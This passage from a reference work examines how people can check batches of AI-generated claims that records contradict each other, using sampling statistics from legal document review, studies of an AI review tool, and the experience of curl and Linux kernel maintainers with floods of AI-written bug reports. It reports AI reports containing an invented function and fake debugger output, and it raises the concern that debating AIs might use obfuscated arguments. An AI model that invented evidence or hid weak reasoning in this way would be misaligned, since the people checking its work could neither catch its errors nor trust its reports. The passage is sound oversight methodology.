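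Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Recchia and colleagues list it among pressures that could lead debaters to use questionable reasoning as questions get harder, but note that others disagree about how serious it is and whether it can be solved. The problem should rarely affect a claim that needs two quotations and three or four assumptions, because an opponent can examine every part. If a claim is as long as the one about the ledger, the judge could refuse to rule until the AI splits it into claims short enough to check completely.

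## Checking a sample: methods from legal document review

Even after a critic or opponent has removed many false claims of contradiction, too many claims may remain for a person to check. Lawyers have a similar problem in e-discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side searches its electronic files for documents that the other side has requested. AI systems can now decide which documents are "responsive", meaning that they fall within a request, and lawyers judge the result by checking a random sample.

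Judging relevance is simpler than judging a contradiction, because a reviewer can compare one document at a time with a written description of the request. In January 2026, LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* predicted that lawyers would also use AI to compare inconsistent statements across datasets, but the studies below tested only decisions about relevance. Their accuracy figures don't apply to contradictions, but most of the sampling methods do.

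### Why lawyers don't recheck everything

A large case can involve millions of documents and hundreds of contract attorneys, according to *Beyond the Bar* (Reff, Traylor and colleagues). *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) cites a lawsuit in which handling 322,524 documents cost about $792,000. If lawyers reread every document after the AI classified it, the AI would save them no reading.

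Reading everything wouldn't guarantee a correct result either. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, when they had found about 20%. In a 2011 study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Some of these misses may be disagreements about what counts as relevant, since people also decided the correct answers.

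### How a validation works

Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the e-discovery software company Relativity, recommend roughly the following process:

1. Define the population, which should include every document in the review, however the AI classified it.
2. Draw a random sample, so that each document has the same chance of selection.
3. Have an expert decide whether each sampled document is responsive, without seeing the AI's decision.
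4. Show the expert the AI's decision wherever the two disagree. The expert may change the first answer, but keeps a log of every change.
5. Use the final answers to estimate how accurate the whole review was, and record the method and the results.

Lawyers usually estimate precision, recall and elusion. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that were in fact responsive. It is easy to confuse with the share of responsive documents that the review missed. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection has 1,000,000 documents, of which 100,000 are responsive. The AI flags 100,000 documents and discards 900,000. The sample gives a precision of 55% and an elusion of 5%, so:

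- responsive documents found = 0.55 × 100,000 = 55,000
- responsive documents missed = 0.05 × 900,000 = 45,000
- recall = 55,000 / (55,000 + 45,000) = 55%

With an elusion of 5%, the review missed about 45,000 relevant documents among the 900,000 it discarded, so it found barely half of the relevant documents, not 95%.

Estimates of recall are also uncertain when responsive documents are rare. In another of their examples, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are responsive and the AI discards 491,500. An expert reads 1,500 of the discarded documents and finds 10 responsive ones. The estimated recall is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 83%. (If people repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.) This range is too narrow because it treats the total of 10,000 as exact, when that figure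 also comes from a sample.

### Estimating the precision of a batch of claims

Precision is the easiest of these measures to apply to claims of contradiction. A checker draws claims at random from a batch, investigates each one fully and counts how many are right. If a share p of n sampled claims is right, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the random sample of Wikipedia facts, people confirmed 23 of CLAIRE's 44 flags, or 52%. The formula gives a margin of about 15 percentage points. The Wilson interval, which is slightly more accurate, runs from 38% to 66%. Both ranges include 50%, so we can't tell from this sample whether most of CLAIRE's flags on Wikipedia are right.

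Checking four times as many claims halves the margin of error. At a precision near 50%, a sample of 100 gives a margin of about 10 points and one of 400 gives about 5. The size of the batch hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 400 gives almost the same margin for a million claims as for 10,000.

If a checker finds no errors at all, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is plainly wrong. A better method is to ask how high the error rate could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. If the error rate is e, the chance that n random claims contain no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

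e ≈ 3/n

If a checker finds no errors in 300 claims, the statistical rule of three lets them be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. A single error would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

Current systems make enough wrong claims about difficult records that a clean sample is unlikely. If half of all claims are right, the chance that five random claims are all right is about 3%. The rule is more useful for narrow types of claim that a program can mostly verify, such as two birth dates under one employee number.

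These calculations account only for random sampling error. If the checker accepts a fifth of the false claims, even a large sample will overestimate precision. FIND's financial experts initially agreed on fewer than 60% of the claims they graded, so disagreement between checkers may matter more than the margin of error.

### Trusting a batch and trusting a claim

A sample can justify relying on a batch for some purposes. An archive's manager could use it to estimate how many contradictions the archive contains, or to decide whether the remaining claims are worth reading. But it can't show whether any particular unchecked claim is right. If a sample of 300 claims from a batch of 10,000 contains no errors, about 100 of the rest could still be false, and the sample gives no way to tell which.

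This matters when someone acts on a single claim. Suppose a company accuses a warehouse worker of falsifying the delivery log because of the claimed conflict over the office chairs. A precision of 99% for the batch would make that claim more credible, but it could be the one in a hundred that is false. Someone would still need to look for a record of when the chairs left the dock.

Sampling each type of claim separately gives a better estimate of how often that type is right. Suppose a checker samples 200 claims about numbers and finds that 80% are right, then samples 200 about definitions and finds that 24% are right. The combined precision is 52%, which describes neither type well. Ahmadia and colleagues call this method stratified sampling and suggest it when there is reason to expect the groups to differ.

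A good validation result applies only to the system and records tested. A new validation may be necessary if the prompt, the model or the collection of documents changes substantially, according to an article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026).

### Why missed contradictions are harder to sample

To estimate elusion, a lawyer can read discarded documents one at a time and decide whether each was responsive. But a single record usually doesn't show whether it contradicts another, so a checker has to sample pairs of records, and contradictory pairs are extremely rare.

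In the earlier example of an archive with 1,000 records, the system finds 45 of the 50 contradictions and discards about 499,000 pairs, including the five contradictions it missed. If a checker reads 1,500 discarded pairs chosen at random, the chance of seeing even one of those five is about 1.5%.

The checker will therefore almost certainly find no contradictions. By the rule of three, up to 0.2% of the discarded pairs, or about 1,000, could still be contradictions, so the system's recall could be anywhere between 4% and 100%. The checker would have to read about 225,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the five missed contradictions. Contradictions that need three records are even harder to sample, because 1,000 records form about 166 million groups of three.

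A checker who samples records instead of pairs is more likely to pick something involved in a missed contradiction. The five missed contradictions could involve ten different records, or 1% of the archive. A random sample of 300 records would then have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. But the checker would still have to search the rest of the archive for anything that conflicts with each sampled record. Comparing all 300 with every other record would mean checking about 255,000 pairs, so this method saves work only with a good search tool. If the tool resembles the one the AI used, it may miss the same contradictions.

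### Looking among the near misses

Reviewers can also concentrate on pairs that the system considered and rejected. The policy pipeline that Sami and colleagues built missed 24 of the 100 planted contradictions. Of these, 16 were among the roughly 400 candidates that the final model rejected, which is few enough for a person to read them all. The other eight were dropped earlier, among about 1.5 million pairs, where a random sample would probably not find them.

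Missed documents can cluster in the same way. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested aiR for Review, Relativity's AI tool, which used GPT-4o, on 1,600 documents from a company's response to a regulator's subpoena. Two lawyers who had led the original review decided which documents were responsive, and were told not to defer to the AI or to the earlier human decisions.

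The tool marked 554 documents as relevant, and 469 of them were responsive. The lawyers found 559 responsive documents in total. The published article, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, therefore gives a precision of 84.7% and a recall of 83.9%, replacing the 89% recall in an earlier draft. The tool also had a "borderline" category, which mattered a great deal:

| AI's category | Documents | Responsive |
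| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk, such as empty files | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |

Of the 90 responsive documents that the tool didn't mark as relevant, 69 were borderline. Counting borderline documents as relevant would raise recall to 96.2% but lower precision to 58.4%. A system that looks for contradictions could also label uncertain pairs as borderline, and a checker could sample those pairs more heavily than the confident rejections. The sample would still miss any pair the system never retrieved.

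Keeling and colleagues also found errors that resemble false claims of contradiction. One category covered only documents from 2023, but the tool wasn't given the dates, which were stored separately from the text. It found all the relevant documents, but about four in five of its flags were wrong. In another part of the collection, human reviewers had context from cover pages, but these were separate files, so the AI judged the documents without them. A system comparing two records would have the same difficulty if it were given their text but not their dates or attachments.

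The two lawyers divided the 1,600 documents between them, so no document received two expert opinions, and the study can't show how often the experts would have disagreed. In a separate test, the AI sorted documents by legal issue, and its answers differed from the original reviewers' on 380 documents. The original reviewers' decisions would have been a poor standard for grading the AI, because when the two lawyers examined these documents, they sided entirely with the AI on 44% and entirely with the original reviewer on 33%. On the rest, the AI and the reviewer were each right about some issues.

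### When an expert sees the AI's reasons

In 2026, Redgrave, the law firm where Keeling and colleagues work, published a second study, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*. It compared aiR for Review with a team of 24 people using active learning, in which software learns from reviewers' decisions to predict which other documents are responsive.

Relativity, which makes both products, distributes the study as independent research in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. The legal services company Cimplifi hosted the documents and ran the human review. According to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), its reviewers did not know they were part of a study. Neither company's announcement names a sponsor, so it is unclear who paid for the work.

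Both reviews covered about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence about compliance with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, including violations or reckless disregard of them. One expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers and marked 73 as responsive. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's blog, reports the following results:

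| | AI tool | Human team with active learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The recall figures depend on only 73 documents. Their 95% intervals are roughly 78% to 93% for the AI and 53% to 74% for the team, so the AI's advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The expert then re-reviewed 151 documents that he had marked as not responsive but the AI had flagged. This time he could see the AI's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed 10 decisions to responsive, or about one in 15. Keeling presents this as evidence that AI can help experts notice what they missed, and points out that the expert kept his original answer in most cases.

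Cameron draws a less favorable conclusion in *Gen AI TAR*. The expert also moved six documents to "borderline", and no second expert judged whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him. If all 10 changes to "responsive" were right, he had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, on his first reading. He might also have reversed some of his "responsive" decisions if he had seen arguments against them, but the study didn't test this.

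The second look covered only documents the AI had flagged, so every change to "responsive" counted in the AI's favor. Adding the 10 documents would raise recall only from 88% to about 89%. A larger concern is overreliance on the AI, which Ahmadia and colleagues warn in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy may increase when an AI gives reasons for its answer. They add that those reasons may not reflect how the AI reached the answer.

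Someone checking a claim of contradiction has the same problem, because the claim reveals the AI's answer. A fairer test would mix the pairs the AI flagged with similar pairs it judged consistent, remove all the explanations, and ask an expert whether both records in each pair could be true. The expert would then see the AI's explanation for every pair on which they disagreed, including those the AI had not flagged. A second expert would judge a log of the first expert's changed answers to measure how often the explanations corrected mistakes and how often they caused them.

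### A check that missed a third of the documents

The human team had checked its own work by sampling the documents it had set aside, a standard method. It estimated that it had found 100% of the responsive documents, but the expert's sample later gave a recall of 64%.

Cameron explains that the check couldn't detect the reviewers' own mistakes. When a reviewer wrongly marked a document as not responsive, the document left the review and the software learned from the mistake. The expert's sample included these documents because it came from the whole collection. Redgrave's researchers caution that the 64% reflects this team and setup, not active learning in general.

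The same gap could arise in checking contradictions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims, and people dismiss 600 of them as false alarms. Sampling the pairs that the AI never flagged would not reveal any real contradictions among the 600. A second checker should therefore also sample the dismissed claims, without seeing the original decisions. This is much easier than sampling unflagged pairs, because real contradictions should be far more common among the 600.

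### What a party has to disclose

People who receive the results of an AI review don't always have a right to see its error rates. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn used aiR for Review to decide which of 204,444 documents were responsive. The plaintiffs asked for the error rate, elusion estimates and the number of people checking the AI's decisions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused their request in an order filed on July 1, 2026.

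eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her two reasons. First, an earlier order in the case required each side to disclose only whether it would use technology-assisted review, the general term for software that predicts which documents are relevant. LinkedIn had done so. Second, courts disfavor requests to investigate how the other side searched its files unless there is a specific deficiency in what it handed over. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review.

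LinkedIn had disclosed more than the order required. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs, in response to their questions, that the AI made the final decisions on responsiveness and needed no training documents, and that people would check samples from each category.

Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls the ruling the first by a federal court to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. Peck, a retired judge, wrote the first opinion approving technology-assisted review, in 2012. But the plaintiffs never challenged that use of generative AI, so the judge didn't have to decide whether it was accurate enough, and the order doesn't bind other courts.

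Parties can agree to share more. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the ruling with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, where both sides agreed to disclose their prompts, validation figures and elusion rates.

As ComplexDiscovery notes, only the side that holds the discarded documents can measure elusion. The same is true when one organization searches its archive for contradictions and gives another a list of claims. The recipient can estimate precision by checking a sample of the list, if it can open the records. It can't estimate recall without access to the rest of the archive, so it would need to ask before the search begins for that access or for the results of a validation.

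## The cost of checking when claims arrive in bulk

Anyone who receives a long list of claimed contradictions has to decide how much of it to check. A useful measure is the time spent per real contradiction confirmed, which depends much more on the false alarms than on the real contradictions.

### The cost of one confirmed contradiction

Suppose an AI makes N claims with a precision of p. Each claim costs g minutes to generate. A checker needs t minutes to confirm a true claim and f minutes to dismiss a false one. The total cost is:

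Npt + N(1 − p)f + Ng

The checker confirms Np contradictions, so each one costs:

t + f(1 − p)/p + g/p

In the archive of 1,000 records described earlier, the AI made 45 true claims and 499 false ones, a precision of about 8.3%. If t is 2 minutes, f is 5 minutes and g is negligible, each confirmed contradiction costs about 57 minutes, and false alarms account for 55 of them. Improving different parts of the process has very different effects:

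| Change | Minutes per confirmed contradiction |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57 |
| Confirm true claims instantly | 55 |
| Halve the time to dismiss a false claim | 30 |
| Raise precision to 50% | 7 |

The cost of generating claims can matter too, because the checker also pays for the claims that fail. If several rounds of AI critique cost as much as half a minute of the checker's time per claim, and one claim in twelve is confirmed, the critique adds the equivalent of six minutes to the cost of each confirmed contradiction.

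The formula assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. If the checker wrongly dismissed a fifth of the true claims after spending five minutes on each, the checking time would rise from 57 to 73 minutes, and the checker would miss nine real contradictions.

### How long to keep looking

The time a check takes isn't fixed, because a checker who hasn't found a fact that reconciles the two records has to choose when to stop looking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models a similar choice for people checking AI drafts, such as a financial brief that may contain a wrong figure.

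In the model, a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the checker takes κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing an error costs R minutes. An error that gets through costs c minutes later on. The expected cost of checking for V minutes, including the consequences, is:

V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + qe^(−V/κ)c

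Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The best time to stop is therefore:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, checking takes more time than it is expected to save. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600, so q† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft.

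Substituting V* into the model shows that if the AI's original error rate is above q†, errors get through in a share q† of drafts, however high the original rate is. A more accurate AI therefore saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until it is so accurate that nobody needs to check it.

Faster checking makes the finished work more accurate. If highlighting halved κ to 2.5 minutes, q† would fall to 0.42%, so half as many errors would get through. The checker would also finish sooner, in about 8 minutes, because each minute of searching would be more likely to find the error.

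Lijo doesn't apply the model to contradictions, but it fits them fairly well if the "error" is a false claim and finding it means finding a fact that reconciles the records. If the costs stay the same and the checker stops as soon as such a fact turns up, the checker should search for about 36 minutes before accepting a claim when precision is 8.3%, and for 24 minutes when it is 50%. Low precision therefore makes true claims slower to confirm as well, because the checker has more reason to doubt them. The 2 minutes assumed earlier are realistic only when the linking assumptions are obvious from the page.

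The paper's one experiment tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than people. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs with nine financial figures each and could look up each figure in the companies' filings. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as a loss of 3 minutes and a missed error as a loss of 10 hours. It checked more when told the error rate was higher, but 96% of the time it looked up either all nine figures or none, instead of adjusting the number gradually as the paper's model predicts.

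In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but the reviewer was sometimes told that only 3% did. When told 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. A system that shows a checker an inflated precision figure could cause similar errors.

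### The end of curl's bug bounty

Software security is the best-documented case of claims that take much less work to make than to check. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, puts the number of installations at about thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026).

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, a program that pays people for reporting security flaws. The program uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards. For several years more than 15% of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, which Stenberg blames partly on a flood of low-quality AI-written reports. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

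The team had to reject fewer than six reports for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports were real, and 19 when only 5% were. Reports that looked credible also took longer to reject. In December 2023, Stenberg spent 19 minutes reading the relevant code three times, looking for a flaw that an AI-assisted report described. He then questioned the reporter and closed the case that afternoon.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a more elaborate example from May 2025. The report included a demonstration of the supposed flaw and fake output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The function the report named didn't exist in curl, so a program that searched the source code for that name could have rejected the report in seconds. A search of the records can likewise reject a claim of contradiction that relies on an invented quotation.

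A widely cited estimate is that each report takes two to eight hours to check. It comes from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. The range is an illustration rather than a measurement, since Robinson said that the work becomes burdensome "if it takes" a maintainer that long. If rejecting a report did take that long, reports with 5% precision would waste 38 to 152 hours for each real vulnerability.

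### Better reports and a longer queue

The reports sent to curl became much better in about March 2026. When someone on social media asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied that it had changed nothing and that "the tooling changed". According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of his posts, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15% or 16%.

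The queue grew anyway, and by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. On one Thursday that month it received 18, as many as in two months of 2024, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on reports.

A real vulnerability makes more work than a false one. The team has to confirm it, judge how serious it is, write a repair, work out which versions it affects and publish an explanation. An invented example shows how better reports can then lengthen the queue. Suppose a real report takes 10 hours and a false one takes 2:

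| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports per week | 4 | 8 |
| Precision | 5% | 15% |
| Hours per confirmed vulnerability | 48 | 21 |
| Total hours per week | 10 | 26 |

The effort per confirmed vulnerability falls by more than half, but the total weekly workload more than doubles. An archive could have the same problem, since someone who confirms a contradiction may still have to find out which record is wrong, correct it and tell the people who relied on it.

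Many reports that curl rejects as vulnerabilities still describe real faults. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) went through 45 findings from an AI tool. The team classed five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The tool's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for faults of any kind. Precision on contradictions will also depend on whether ambiguous wording and outdated entries count, so the sender and the checker should agree on this before the search starts.

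curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to work they had neglected, but the pressure returned. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, reports that the October release would repair 22 of them, one of them serious. Since October 26, the project has handled all but the most serious reports in public, as Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains. He expects this to spread the work among more people but not to reduce the work per report.

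### The Linux kernel

The security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has had a similar experience. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), longtime kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau says the team received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to about 10 a week over the following year, an increase he attributes entirely to worthless AI reports. Since the start of 2026, the team has received 5 to 10 a day. Most are now correct, and the team has had to bring in more maintainers.

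The team also began to receive duplicate reports every day because different people were finding the same bugs with AI tools. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* reported that maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes that were already weeks old.

The number of claims may eventually fall. Tarreau, in a comment quoted by rgmoore (2026) in *Significant raise of reports*, suspects that people are now reporting bugs faster than programmers create them, so the reports could be clearing a long backlog. An archive that no longer changes also contains a limited number of contradictions, but there is no such limit on false alarms, because each new model or prompt can produce different ones.

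### True reports that people don't understand

A checker may also dismiss a true claim because the explanation is hard to follow. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe their experience of selling Coverity, a static analysis tool, which looks for bugs in code without running it. Users who didn't understand an error often labelled it a false alarm. When more than about 30% of reported errors were false alarms, users also tended to stop trusting the tool and then dismiss complicated but genuine bugs, which made it seem even less accurate.

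In response, the company for years did not report errors in how simultaneous parts of a program interact, because explaining them to users was harder than finding them. The 30% is a rule of thumb, since it comes from a commercial team's account of its customers and not a controlled experiment. But most of the systems described earlier have higher false alarm rates, and a contradiction that depends on six table cells and an accounting definition could easily be dismissed as a mistake.

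### Comparing the remedies

Security teams have tried or proposed several ways to reduce the work. The table applies five of them to the archive's 544 claims, using the same checking times as before. The effects in brackets are invented, except the 6%, which comes from Guan's matching rates for quotations.

| Remedy | Real contradictions confirmed | Checking time | Minutes per confirmed contradiction |
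| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 | 43 hours | 57 |
| Require matching quotations (rejects 6% of true claims and 30% of false ones) | 42 | 31 hours | 43 |
| First check by the sender (passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones) | 40 or 41 | 10 hours | 14 |
| Limit of 100 claims, chosen at random | 8 | 8 hours | 57 |
| Limit of 100 claims, ranked by confidence (30 are true) | 30 | 7 hours | 14 |
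| Merge false claims into groups of five with the same cause | 45 | 10 hours | 13 |

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires every report to include a reproducer, a way to trigger the bug and confirm that it happens. The stated reason is that a bug nobody can reproduce isn't exploitable, and so isn't a security bug. Quotations that a program has matched to the records partly serve the same purpose for a claimed contradiction, because they confirm that the records contain the quoted words.

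A reproducer shows a fault happening, but two quotations don't show that the records conflict, because another fact may reconcile them. In May 2026, curl received five findings that Anthropic's Mythos model had labelled "confirmed". After several hours, the team accepted one as a vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described behavior that curl's documentation already explained. The documentation was the reconciling fact in those cases, and no quotation from the code would have revealed it.

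Requiring two quotations also loses contradictions that consist of something missing, unless the sender may list failed searches instead.

The kernel's rules say that people who use AI should test the reproducer and a proposed repair themselves. In the patch that introduced these rules, Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation*, writes that reports usually meet the team's standards when the sender has verified both the bug and the repair. The sender of a claimed contradiction can do a similar check by opening both records, reading the surrounding text and looking for the fact most likely to reconcile them.

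Requiring senders to check claims before submitting them moves work to the sender, so the total work falls only if senders can check with less effort or decide not to send weak claims. Reviewers will also never see a real contradiction that a sender wrongly rejects. Asking people to say that they have checked isn't enough. The curl project once required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. A form that asks senders which facts they looked for to reconcile the records is harder to fill in without doing the work, although an AI could still invent the searches.

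**Rate limits.** A limit caps the time spent checking, but it reduces the time per confirmed contradiction only if the sender chooses the best claims. If the sender chooses at random, the share of real contradictions found falls in proportion to the number of claims left out. Stenberg has asked for reporting systems that can limit how often someone submits reports. He opposes charging a fee, partly because it would discourage some people with real findings. Limits suit archives better than security because an old contradiction can usually wait longer than an exploitable flaw.

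Ranking claims by confidence discards none of them, but a checker who stops partway down the list misses every real contradiction below that point. The ranking helps only if claims with higher scores are more likely to be correct. Senders who benefit from attention have a reason to exaggerate, and Stenberg told an audience in February 2026 that the prospect of a large reward was why "every report is labeled critical". The receiving organization should therefore calculate the scores itself and check a random sample of low-ranked claims to see what it is missing.

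Merging duplicate claims may help more with contradictions than with software bugs, because a single misunderstanding can produce hundreds of false claims. If one department's reports use calendar years and another's use fiscal years, a checker can investigate the difference once and apply the answer to every claim that depends on it. Merging exact duplicates loses no real contradictions, but merging by cause can, because one claim in the group may be a real contradiction with a different explanation. The checker should test a few claims from each group before dismissing the rest.

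A second report of the same contradiction is weak evidence that it is real, since two models may share a mistake. According to the kernel's documentation, reporters should treat bugs found with AI as public, because several people often find them on the same day. An archive could likewise keep a shared list of claims, including dismissed ones and the facts that reconciled the records, so that a program can recognize repeats. If the records are confidential, the list would have to stay within the organization.

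### Rules for submitting claims

The following rules are this reference's own adaptation of the kernel's requirements and Stenberg's advice to reporters. Nobody has tested them on contradictions.

1. Begin with two or three sentences that say what conflicts and why it matters. Stenberg wants a person to write this part, because someone who can't explain the problem hasn't understood it.
2. Identify the exact version of each record. The kernel team won't process a report that gives only "latest" as the version, and many of the reports it receives describe bugs that are already repaired.
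3. Quote both passages exactly, or list the searches that failed to find something.
4. State the linking assumptions and the reconciling facts searched for, with the results.
5. Leave out speculation about the consequences. Kernel maintainers complain that AI reports invent theoretical dangers and bury the important details in pages of text.
6. Search the list of earlier claims, and add new evidence to an existing claim instead of submitting it again.
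7. Remain available to answer questions. The kernel team may abandon a report if the sender can't discuss it.

Strict rules will exclude some true claims because the people making them lack the time or access to comply. An employee may notice that two reports disagree but have permission to open only one. In the kernel's documentation, the team tells people who are unsure whether a bug qualifies to report it privately, because it would rather examine a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability. An archive could similarly set aside a few hours a week to review incomplete claims from people, while applying the full rules to anything an AI submits in bulk.
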